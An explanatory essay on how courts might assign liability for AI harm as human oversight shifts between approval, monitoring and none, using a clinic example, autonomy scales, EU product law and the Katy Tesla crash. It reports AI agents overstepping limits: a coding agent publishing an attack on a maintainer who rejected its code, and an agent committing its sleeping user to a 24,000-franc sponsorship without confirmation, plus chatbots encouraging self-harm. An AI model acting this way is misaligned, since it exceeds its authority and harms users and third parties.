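# Assigning liability for AI harm when the degree of human oversight changes

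## What oversight stages are and how liability for harm is decided

Liability for AI harm is the legal responsibility to pay for an injury or loss that an AI system has caused. It falls on people and companies, because an AI system owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Which of them has to pay often depends on whether a human approved the system's act, watched it happen, or knew nothing of it. This degree of human oversight can change during the life of a system, and sometimes during a single car journey. A court therefore has to find out which degree of oversight applied to the harmful act before it can judge anybody's conduct.

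### The three stages

An oversight stage is the arrangement that determines what a person can and should do about a particular act of an AI system before the act takes effect. A person can intervene only if the information reaches them in time and they have a means of stopping the act. What they should do depends on their duties under the law, a contract or their employer's instructions. The stage applies to each act rather than to the whole system, because the same system may need approval for some acts and not for others.

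Three names are in common use:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person approves or carries out each act before it takes effect. An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for its user to press "send" works this way.
- Human-on-the-loop: the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. A car that holds its lane on the motorway while the driver watches the road is the familiar case.
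- Human-out-of-the-loop: the act takes effect with nobody reviewing it or able to stop it. A spam filter that deletes a message before the recipient has seen it is one example.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the three names in much the same sense, but also shows that one name can cover different degrees of human influence. In one of its examples, a route planner offers a single route, which the driver can only take or ignore, with no influence on the calculation. If the planner instead offers the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and the most reliable routes, the driver finishes the calculation by choosing one. Under the definitions above, both drivers are in the loop because the car doesn't move until they act, but the second has more say over the result. Finer scales of autonomy try to capture such differences.

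A second complication is that the stage of oversight may differ between the documents, the practice and the law. Stated oversight is what the documents describe, actual oversight is what took place, and required oversight is what the law demanded. For example, a bank may state in its policy that a loan officer reads every refusal the system proposes, while the officer actually clicks through forty a minute and a statute requires a genuine review. All three matter in a lawsuit, for different reasons, so a witness who testifies about "human oversight" needs to specify which one is meant.

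The oversight stage also does not determine by itself who is liable. Chiodo and colleagues warn that assuming whoever pressed the button is responsible leads to "scapegoating", in which the human takes the blame for failures they often had no power to prevent.

### The parties

The developer builds the AI system or places it on the market. In EU law this party is the "provider" or the "manufacturer", depending on the statute. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides how it is overseen. The overseer is the individual whose job is to approve, monitor or stop the system's acts. The user gives the system instructions or relies on its output, and the victim suffers the harm.

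These are roles, and one person can hold several. The driver of a lane-keeping car is its user and overseer, and also the victim if the car hits a wall. A hospital that writes its own scheduling program is both developer and deployer. The distinction between deployer and overseer matters most in practice, because the deployer decides how many cases the overseer has to check and how much time to allow for each.

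### How the stage changes

Some changes in human oversight take seconds. A driver who grips the wheel of a lane-keeping car goes from watching to driving, and goes back to watching after letting go. The period in which control passes from one to the other is called a handover, during which it may be unclear whether the system or the human is in control. The only record of such a change, if there is one, is in the car's data.

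Other changes come from a decision during deployment. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent propose refunds, and an employee approves each one during a three-month trial. The employee almost never refuses, so the manager drops the approval step. An identifiable person considered the matter and chose less oversight, probably leaving emails or minutes behind, and a court can ask whether that choice was careless.

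A developer can also change the oversight stage through a software update. The new version might send by default what the old one held for approval, or shorten the time in which a person can object. The deployer may not notice, in which case its written policy will still describe the old stage while the system runs in the new one. It is also fairly common for both parties to contribute to the change, as when an update adds an automatic mode and the deployer switches it on.

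### The legal tools

A victim can usually bring several kinds of claim at once against different defendants. For example, a cyclist might be hit by a delivery van that steers itself while its driver watches the road.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The cyclist has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken, and that the breach caused the injury. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, and reading a text message at the wheel would breach it. But if the cyclist swerved out so late that even an attentive driver could not have braked in time, the breach did not cause the injury and the claim against the driver fails.

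Foreseeability limits liability for negligence in two ways. Nobody has to guard against a danger that a reasonable person could not have foreseen, and a careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that such a person could have foreseen. Disputes about AI systems tend to be over how specific the foresight must be. A developer may know that its system makes a serious mistake in one case out of ten thousand, but not which cases.

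The oversight stage affects a negligence claim mainly through breach and causation. It determines what the overseer had the chance to do, and therefore what a reasonable overseer would have done and whether doing so would have prevented the harm.

Under strict liability for defective products, the cyclist who sues the manufacturer has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. How strict this is in practice depends on how courts define "defective". If they infer a defect from almost any accident, the manufacturer comes close to insuring everyone its product hurts, whereas requiring proof that a better design was available and affordable makes the claim resemble one for negligence. For an AI system that is safer than a human on average but still sometimes fails, courts will have to decide whether a single failure is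 a defect.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. It applies to products "placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026", while the 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

The original text gave the date as "after 9 December", as many summaries do. Neither set of rules therefore covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself, since the 1985 rules cover only those that reached it before that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

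As to scope, the directive's thirteenth recital, which the legislation service Lexaris reproduces, treats software as a product whether it sits on a device or reaches the customer through the cloud. Information as such is not a product, and free and open-source software is outside the directive when nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Only natural persons can claim, for these kinds of damage:

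- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, though several presumptions make this easier. A manufacturer is also responsible for software updates within its control. An organisation that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so the hospital that made its own scheduling program would too.

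A directive takes effect through national laws, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. In the summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia and lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished in November. Germany passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), reported on 1 December that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from the 9th. At least five states had therefore passed their laws days before the deadline. A directive binds states and not private companies, so in a country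 that is late, a victim cannot sue a manufacturer on the directive alone. But the national court has to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

The directive leaves claims under national negligence and contract law intact. These claims matter because the directive does not apply to a deployer that only uses someone else's product. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

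Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If the van driver was negligent, the cyclist can claim from the delivery company without showing that the company itself did anything wrong. If the driver took all reasonable care, the company is not vicariously liable, and the cyclist must show either that the van was defective or that the company itself was careless, for example by setting a delivery schedule that kept the driver looking at a screen. The steering software's mistakes do not count as an employee's wrong, because the software is not an employee.

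Contract governs what the parties have promised each other. The delivery company's agreement with the van's manufacturer may contain a warranty (a promise about how the system performs), a cap on damages, or an indemnity (a promise to reimburse the other side for claims that third parties bring). The cyclist is not a party to that agreement, so a cap in it does not reduce what the cyclist can recover from either company. Under the 2024 directive, no contract term can limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability under the directive to the injured person, even if that person signed it. Contracts mostly decide who bears the cost after the victim has received the money.

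### The clinic example

A clinic uses an AI system to renew repeat prescriptions. An outside developer supplies the system, and a pharmacist employed by the clinic oversees it. The clinic changes the arrangement twice in one year.

| Period | What happens to a renewal | Oversight stage |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | The pharmacist approves each one before it goes out | Human-in-the-loop |
| April to September | It goes out after one hour unless the pharmacist stops it | Human-on-the-loop |
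| From October | It goes out with nobody looking beforehand; the clinic checks 5% afterwards | Human-out-of-the-loop |

On 28 September the system issues a renewal that should not have gone out. On 10 October the medicine injures the patient. The loss is $1,000,000.

If the developer first put the system on the market in January 2027, the 2024 directive would govern the patient's claim against the developer in an EU country. If the system had reached the market before 9 December 2026, the older rules under the 1985 directive would apply. That directive does not mention software, so the patient might first have to argue that the system was a product.

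The case is awkward because twelve days passed between the renewal and the injury. On the day of the renewal, the pharmacist had an hour to stop it. By the day of the injury, the clinic had stopped reviewing renewals in advance, and its later checks had only a one-in-twenty chance of selecting any given renewal, if they reached back to September at all. It is also unknown whether the pharmacist looked at this renewal during that hour, or was even at work.

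A court, an insurer or a legislator with this case on the desk would have to answer roughly the following, in this order:

1. Which act caused the injury, and to which oversight stage did that act belong?
2. How can the patient, the clinic or the developer prove which stage was in force, and does the interaction log (the time-stamped record of instructions, system actions, approvals and permissions) settle it?
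3. What if the harm arises during a handover, when control is passing between the system and a human?
4. Did the pharmacist take reasonable care, given the number of renewals and the known tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias?
5. Who would pay if the system had issued the same renewal in October, with nobody watching?
6. Was the clinic at fault for reducing oversight in April and again in October, and does the developer share that fault?
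7. How should the court divide the $1,000,000 into percentages among those at fault (comparative fault), and may the patient collect the whole sum from any one of them (joint and several liability)?
8. Should legislators write rules that tie liability directly to the oversight stage?
9. Which division of the loss would give developers, deployers and overseers the best reasons to take care, according to economic models?
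10. Which of the possible answers do the present law and the evidence support?

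## Classifying the act that caused the harm

Oversight stages apply to individual acts rather than to the whole system, and even a single task can include acts at different stages. A court therefore first has to identify the act that caused the harm.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code on its own, had published a personal attack on the maintainer, who had rejected a piece of its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and did not read the post before it appeared. So a person reviewed the code before it could take effect, but nobody reviewed the blog post. A single classification for the whole agent would be wrong about one of these acts.

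The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems has the same difficulty. In a set of slides, the OECD (2022) rated credit-scoring systems as having medium autonomy, with a human on the loop. But one bank may have a loan officer sign every refusal, and another may automatically refuse applicants below a certain score, so the rating fits only some uses of the same software. For a general-purpose system, the OECD adds that nearly all the answers depend on the application.

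Calling the system an "agent" does not settle the classification either because, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*, people use the word both for systems that only call tools and for systems that pursue a long objective by themselves. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) takes a more useful approach, in which the same team member, human or AI, can have different autonomy levels depending on the task, the context and the team's rules for making decisions.

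### Who stood between the act and the victim

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases to find out whether companies had warned investors about such risks. For each incident, their coding manual tells the coder to identify the act that caused the harm and then answer the question "Who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed?" The possible answers are the four levels of action autonomy that the OECD (2021) lists alongside the ratings "no", "low", "medium" and "high".

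| Level | The act through which the harm occurred | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Human support | A person's own act, with the system as a tool | A fraudster imitates a relative with a voice generator |
| Human-in-the-loop | A decision, draft, alert or score that a person approved or carried out case by case | Police officers arrest a man after a false face match |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system's own act, while a person monitored it and could intervene | A lane-keeping car hits a barrier while its driver is watching |
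| Human-out-of-the-loop | An act that nobody reviewed or could stop | A platform suspends an account when a score passes a threshold |

A coder who finds no evidence in the sources enters "unknown", but a court still has to decide which party loses when the log is missing.

The usual three names leave out a level called "human support". At this level, the system performs no act that someone would have to oversee, so the law can treat the harm as the person's own doing unless the tool was defective. Human support can be hard to distinguish from human-in-the-loop. The difference depends on whether the person made the decision with the system's help or approved a decision that the system had produced.

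Two of the coding rules are useful in court. First, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The student was reading every message and could have closed the window, but nobody else reviewed the messages before the student saw them, so the rule classifies this as a human-out-of-the-loop act. Second, an organisation is in the loop only if a person reviews each case. When a bank's board approves the cut-off score for loans, it makes a decision about oversight, but no human is in the loop when the system refuses a particular customer.

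The paper analyzes what companies disclosed, so it does not report how many incidents fell at each level and cannot be cited for the share of AI harm that occurs with no human in the loop. Other researchers could count the incidents, because the public dataset includes the level, but they would need to check the coding first. Two language models did most of the coding. One of them agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents, but the published agreement figures are for other labels, such as the type of risk and who suffered the harm.

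### Scales of autonomy for agents

Engineers have graded automation since the 1970s, when Sheridan and Verplank created a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Several recent scales are designed for AI agents, and a party in a lawsuit may well cite one as evidence of how much oversight there was.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built theirs on the role of the user. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the same five levels:

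1. Operator: the user directs every action.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and act together.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it needs approval in specified risky situations.
5. Observer: the agent acts with full autonomy and the user can only monitor it.

The approver level shows why such a label cannot replace a finding about the act. An agent may ask permission to delete a database, which makes that act human-in-the-loop, after taking a hundred smaller actions that nobody approved. Feng and colleagues list two open problems: how to prevent "meaningless approvals", and how an agent can recognise a consequential action that the user has not specified in advance. If the agent does not recognise such an action, it will not ask the user to approve it.

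In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil object that most scales confuse what a system can do with what its owner allows it to do. They compare AI agents to employees, who may be able to do something but still need approval. They therefore grade each system twice, from C1 to C5 for capability and from A1 to A5 for permitted autonomy.

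One of their examples is a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair from a general instruction, which makes it a C4. The company runs it at A3, under a supervisor who approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The company could also run it at A2, where it would only recommend repairs and a person would carry them out.

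Keeping the two grades apart helps a court. The capability grade is evidence of what the company could foresee if its controls failed, and the permission grade is evidence of what the company authorised. Neither establishes the stage of a particular repair. At A3, some actions need approval, while others can go ahead without it if they are reversible or if the company has safeguards against the damage. The court would still need to know which kind this one was, and whether the supervisor was there. (There is also a five-level scale designed for assigning liability, but it is a proposal for future rules.)

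### Yao's framework: was the act part of the job?

Knowing who could have stopped an act does not tell a court whether the act belonged to the task that somebody gave the system. Yao deals with this by drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people act together when their plans fit into each other, they respond to each other, and both know this. Yao does not claim that AI systems share plans with people in this sense. The theory serves to locate the point where the system's steps left the user's plan, and Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

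- Pure tool use. A person controls each step and decides what to do with the result, as with a calculator or a search engine.
- Collaborative planning. Either the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means ("book me a flight"), or the system recommends something and the human carries it out. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, are Yao's example of a human carrying out what a system supplied.
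- Autonomous drift. The system changes its own subgoals or takes steps without checking with the user, and so leaves any plan the user could have endorsed.

To sort a harmful step, the court puts four questions to the interaction log:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Do the system's stated subgoals and its use of tools lead from that objective to the harmful step, so that the step was a means of achieving it?
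3. Was the step within the system's declared scope and the permissions it had?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

The answers mainly separate an agent that chose an unauthorised means to the user's goal from one that pursued a different goal. Crossing a high-risk boundary does not change the type, but it means that the system should have asked for confirmation. Each type leads to a different part of existing American law:

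| What the log shows | Doctrine | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person controlled each step | Product defect and failure to warn | The developer, if the tool was defective or lacked warnings |
| The agent chose an unauthorised means to the user's goal | Control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained; the user, if the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
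| The system recommended and a person carried it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who skipped the checks; the developer, if the system hid its uncertainty |
| The agent pursued a goal that no human gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

The control test comes from the law on hiring. Someone who tells a worker how to do the job is an employer and is liable for the worker's wrongs, whereas someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Negligent misrepresentation covers businesses that carelessly supply false information to people who justifiably rely on it. Under the doctrine of "frolic and detour", an employer is still liable when an employee deviates slightly from work (a detour), but not when the employee has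 gone off entirely on private business (a frolic).

The analogies with contractors and employees are incomplete because a victim can sue a careless contractor or an employee on a frolic, but not an AI agent. Yao makes the developer or deployer liable instead, which may be good policy but does not follow from the rules on contractors and employees. A court could accept that the user is like a contractor's client, conclude that the user owes nothing, and leave the victim to prove a separate case against the developer. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, add that American agency law requires an agent to be a person, so the rules on employees do not apply directly to software. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

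### The Davos sponsorship

Yao applies the framework to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

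The harmful step is the agreement to pay, not the search for contacts or the emails. Heyneman had set access to Davos as the overall objective. The sponsorship is connected to that objective, since the agent found contacts, wrote to them, negotiated, and accepted a price for getting in. Whether the agreement was within the agent's permissions depends on its settings. If it had authority to send messages but not to commit money, it exceeded them. Either way, the agreement crossed a high-risk boundary, because it purported to commit Heyneman to a large payment to a third party and the agent did not ask him first.

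Given these answers, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end, and the control test applies. Heyneman did not choose the contacts, the negotiating position or the terms, and in Yao's view a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent had no spending cap and could agree to payments without asking for confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts or pay. Contract law separately determines whether the organisers could have held him to the sponsorship.

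The oversight stage is easier to determine. Heyneman was asleep, so the agreement was a human-out-of-the-loop act. The later payment of 4,000 euros was his own act.

How broadly to read the objective is still open to argument, because almost any act can look like a means if the goal is vague enough. The coding agent's attack on the maintainer could count as drift, as Yao suggests, because it had no basis in the operator's instructions. A lawyer for the maintainer might reply that putting pressure on a reviewer is a means of getting code accepted. This matters because the user drops out of the case if the agent was drifting, but may still be liable if it was pursuing the user's goal by bad means. Litigants are therefore likely to argue over the wording of the original instruction.

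### Stated, actual and required oversight of one act

Even after a court has identified the act, there may be three different answers about how it was overseen. An example is a single loan refusal at the bank whose loan officer clicks through forty a minute, although the bank's policy is that the officer reads each one.

The stated oversight is human-in-the-loop, as the bank told its customers, its regulator and perhaps its insurer. It matters for claims that the bank misled them or broke a contract. The required oversight depends on the law that governs the decision. Mukherjee and Chang note that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank that relies on human involvement to stay outside this rule therefore needs the involvement to be real.

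The actual oversight is harder to establish. The officer approved forty files a minute, which left a second and a half for each, and nobody can read a loan file in that time. The officer had no real chance to catch the mistake, so in practice the refusal took effect with no human in the loop. However, the log contains an approval for this case, and a researcher coding the incident from the log alone would probably enter "human-in-the-loop".

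It would be different if the officer had five minutes for each file and chose not to read it. There would still be no oversight, but the officer would have had the opportunity, so the stage would be human-in-the-loop and the failure to read would be a possible breach of duty. The public AI Incident Database defines a human as on the loop only if that person "actively observes" the system and can override it. This definition suits researchers who want to know what happened, but in court, a supervisor who dozed off would no longer be on the loop and could argue that there had been no duty to watch. It is safer to classify the act by the opportunity the person had and the duty to use it, and to treat neglect of that opportunity as a question of fault.

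### Is autonomy too fluid to classify?

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can reliably separate the human's part from the machine's. They describe the autonomy of modern agents as stochastic, because the same request can lead to different steps; dynamic, because the user and the agent adapt to each other; and fluid, because the degree of human control changes with the context while the system is running. They argue that after many rounds of feedback, it can be impossible to tell whether an output came from the user's instructions, the agent's own choices or both.

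Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a hiring agent that gradually learns to rank candidates from marginalised groups lower. The cause could be the developer's training data, the employer's settings or the agent's later adaptation, and a court may be unable to tell which. They would therefore stop trying to separate these contributions. They suggest strict liability for developers of certain high-risk agents, wider liability for organisations that use them, or compensation funds that pay without any finding of fault.

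Yao replies that a court can classify just the part of the log that contains the harmful step, rather than the whole relationship, even if the earlier and later parts belong to other types. Mukherjee and Chang partly concede the point in their discussion of copyright, where they accept that clear logs can sometimes separate what the human wrote from what the AI did.

The objection and the reply are partly about different questions. Mukherjee and Chang ask why the system behaved as it did, and there may be no good answer for an agent that has adapted to its user over months. The oversight stage depends on whether somebody could have stopped a particular act before it took effect, not on whether the agent was predictable. If the hiring agent rejected a candidate at 09:12 and no recruiter saw the application, the act was human-out-of-the-loop, whatever the origin of the bias.

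The objection has more force against Yao's second question, because a court has to decide whether a step served the user's goal, and that goal may have shifted during the interaction. It also has force when harm builds up slowly. Yao discusses a scenario, based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, in which an AI companion drifts over many conversations towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. Each message is easy to classify as a human-out-of-the-loop act. But the harm may not have been caused by any single message, so a court would have to look at the whole series and at the design that allowed it.

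### The clinic: 28 September or 10 October?

In the clinic example, the system issued the wrong renewal on 28 September, when the pharmacist had an hour to stop each one. The medicine injured the patient on 10 October, when renewals went out without anyone checking them first. The stage in effect on 28 September, human-on-the-loop, is the one that counts, because the renewal caused the injury and the pharmacist could have stopped it from going out only then.

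This follows from negligence law, under which a court judges people by their position at the time. The clinic's new arrangement in October did not change what the pharmacist could do in September. Using the date of the injury would also produce arbitrary results. Suppose the pharmacist had personally approved a wrong renewal on 30 March and the patient had fallen ill on 10 April. Classifying the act by the date of injury would treat that approval as a failure to object, only because the medicine took eleven days to cause harm.

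The date of the injury still matters for other purposes, such as calculating the loss. Coders for Allmendinger and colleagues also take the autonomy level from the act and the incident date from when the harm began. They would record this case as human-on-the-loop and date it 10 October. This research convention does not bind a court, but it shows that a case can be classified by the act and dated by the harm.

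The October arrangement becomes relevant if the patient makes a different complaint, that the clinic should have discovered the mistake after 1 October and warned the patient in time. The renewal would still be a September act, but that failure would be the clinic's own omission, and the court would judge it by the checks the clinic was running, or should have been running, in October.

"Human-on-the-loop" was only the stated level of oversight on 28 September. If the pharmacist was off work that day and nobody had taken over, no human could actually have stopped the renewal. If the law required a pharmacist to approve each renewal, it required human-in-the-loop oversight, and the clinic had been below the legal standard since April.

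On Yao's questions, the system was not drifting, because the clinic had set the objective of renewing repeat prescriptions and this renewal was a direct, if mistaken, way of pursuing it. The renewal was also a high-risk step, because it affected a patient. Yao's proposed standard would require somebody to confirm such a step before the system takes it, and an hour without an objection from the pharmacist does not count as confirmation.

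## Proving which stage was in force when the harm happened

The clinic's policy proves only what oversight the clinic stated for the 28 September renewal, so a court needs other evidence of the actual oversight. In a civil case, the party that relies on a disputed fact usually has to prove that it is more likely true than not. A patient who sues over the pharmacist's inattention therefore has to prove that the pharmacist was there to oversee the renewal. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the patient loses on that point.

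### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigators generally secure first what a machine will soon overwrite, and test people's accounts against it afterwards.

Proving which stage was in force usually starts with the device's own records. A car's event data recorder saves the last seconds before an impact, including the speed and the use of the accelerator and brake. The data show what the controls did and when, but not why the driver's foot was on the pedal or where the driver was looking. The recording may also be too short, because the US minimum for a 2025 model-year car is five seconds. The rule does not require any record of whether driver assistance was on.

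The interaction log covers a longer period. It can show what instructions the system received, which tools it used, whether it sent a warning and when the act took effect, but not that anyone read the warning. If an AI agent has written down a reason for a step, the log proves only that the agent produced those words, because a language model's explanation may not match the process that led to the step. Differences between clocks can also make events appear out of order. If the clinic's server clock runs three minutes ahead of the developer's, an order to stop a renewal may look late even though it arrived in time.

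Approval records link a named account to a decision. The intervals between approvals are often more informative than the approvals themselves, as with the loan officer who had a second and a half for each file. But a colleague may have used the account, and a long interval may mean careful reading or a break. Oversight is harder to reconstruct in human-on-the-loop systems, because a supervisor who checks an act and finds nothing wrong leaves no approval record. Unless the system also records which items a person opened, the log looks the same as if nobody had been there.

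Permission settings determine what a system can do without human approval. An investigator needs the history of these settings, since a screenshot shows only the settings at the time it was taken. Even the settings in force when the harm happened don't prove that the controls worked, because a stop button can appear on the screen and fail to stop the system.

The software version matters because an update can change what a setting does. An expert who knows the version number can read the release notes and perhaps rerun the case. However, a developer that runs its system in the cloud may have deleted the old version, and a system that can give different answers to the same input may not repeat the mistake.

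Rotas, leave records and computer log-ins can show whether anyone was on duty to intervene, and the workload shows how much time they had for each case. These records can rule out oversight more easily than they can prove it. If the only pharmacist was on a plane, nobody was watching, but a pharmacist at the desk may have been busy with something else.

Investigators should take statements early, while memories are fresh, but weigh them after the other evidence. Only the people involved can explain that an alarm went off so often that everyone muted it, or that a manager told staff to ignore the queue on Fridays. But they also have the most to lose, and may misremember a few seconds of confusion.

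### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, at about 8:03 p.m., a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, who was inside. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary page from the US board that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling east on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where through traffic has to turn right. Security footage showed the car continuing straight through the junction, leaving the road and hitting the house. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph, in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road.

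The driver, Michael Butler, was alone in the car and had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Despite the name, Tesla classes FSD as Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE, where the system continuously assists with steering, braking and acceleration while the driver remains fully responsible. The stated oversight was therefore human-on-the-loop.

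Butler told first responders that the car was in FSD mode while he was making deliveries, and that he passed out before the crash, according to the court records in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident*. TechSpot adds from the arrest affidavit that he said he was changing the music at the time. He let investigators download the car's camera footage, speed logs and pedal data. Fox 26 and Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* give this sequence from the court documents:

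1. After what was probably Butler's last delivery, FSD drove the car through the neighbourhood.
2. As the car approached a stop sign, Butler pressed the accelerator and carried it through the intersection.
3. FSD switched on the left turn signal and began to steer left, towards the next delivery.
4. Butler pressed the accelerator again. The steering wheel started turning right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where Avila lived.
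5. The accelerator went to 100%. The car reached 73 mph, hit a kerb, left the ground and struck the house. Nobody had touched the brake in the final minute.

Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interfering floor mat, and medical tests showed no seizure, stroke, heart attack, alcohol or drugs. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July. He had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause of the crash.

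Butler's account seems to say that the software drove the car into the house, which the pedal data contradict. But the data don't show what he intended, because the recorder would show the same reading whether he sped up on purpose or pressed the wrong pedal. Prosecutors rely on phone searches such as "tesla fsd too timid" as evidence that he sped up on purpose. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, thinks it more likely that he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. The timing is also unclear from the press reports. Fox 26 reports that the pedal reached 100% within six seconds, while Electrek reports that Butler held it to the floor for about six seconds.

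### How FSD could be both engaged and overridden

The NTSB says FSD was engaged at the time of the crash, but also that Butler "manually overrode" it beforehand. Both can be true because FSD controls several things at once. "Engaged" means the driver had switched the system on, and "overrode" means a driver's command took priority over one of the system's, in this case its choice of speed.

How much FSD still controlled is less certain. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* compares the crash with the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, where pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control in Tesla's Autopilot but not its automatic steering, emergency braking or collision warning. Its author is not certain that FSD responds the same way, but thinks "overridden" is probably at least somewhat misleading. Electrek maintains that FSD keeps steering while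 the driver sets the speed. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, reported the NTSB's findings under a headline that described a human as steering the car, although the NTSB's page mentions only the accelerator.

A court would therefore have to ask who controlled each function in the last few seconds:

| Function | Published evidence | Who was in control |
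|---|---|---|
| Speed | Accelerator at 100% | Butler |
| Steering | FSD began a left turn, then the wheel turned right | Butler, FSD or one after the other |
| Braking | No use of the brake pedal in the last minute | Unclear whether FSD could still brake |

If the acceleration killed Avila, the harmful act was Butler's own, not something the system did under his supervision. If the family argues that FSD should have braked or steered away, they are objecting to how the system behaved while Butler was supposed to be monitoring it. A record of the force on the steering wheel would help show whether Butler or FSD turned it. The family's lawyers have said they intend to obtain the car's "collision snapshot" data and reach their own conclusion.

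*Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reported that the family had sued both Tesla and Butler less than a week after the crash. Investigators had not yet confirmed that any automated system was on. Suing both made sense for claimants who could not see the data, because either defendant might have been in control and each held part of the evidence.

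### The 30-second rule and Tesla's redactions

In US crash reporting, "engaged" has a much broader meaning. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the car rejected it. At 70 mph, a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver may have been in full control for most of that distance.

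The order's broad reporting requirement helps NHTSA find defects. If manufacturers only had to report systems that were on at the moment of impact, a system that switched itself off a second earlier would not appear in the data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism, keeps it in its current form and says it plans to turn it into a regulation. But a lawyer can't cite an "engaged" report as proof that the software was driving at impact.

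The lack of a report is weak evidence too. Manufacturers must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them, and late reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. Yet NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla over numerous reports that the company had filed several months or more after the crashes.

The public sees only part of what manufacturers submit. A company can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Electrek analysed the data and found that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports and the other two fields in virtually all of them. Almost no other carmaker does this. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes.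 Its customers probably drive more miles with these systems on, so Electrek accepts that this share is not in itself evidence of worse safety.

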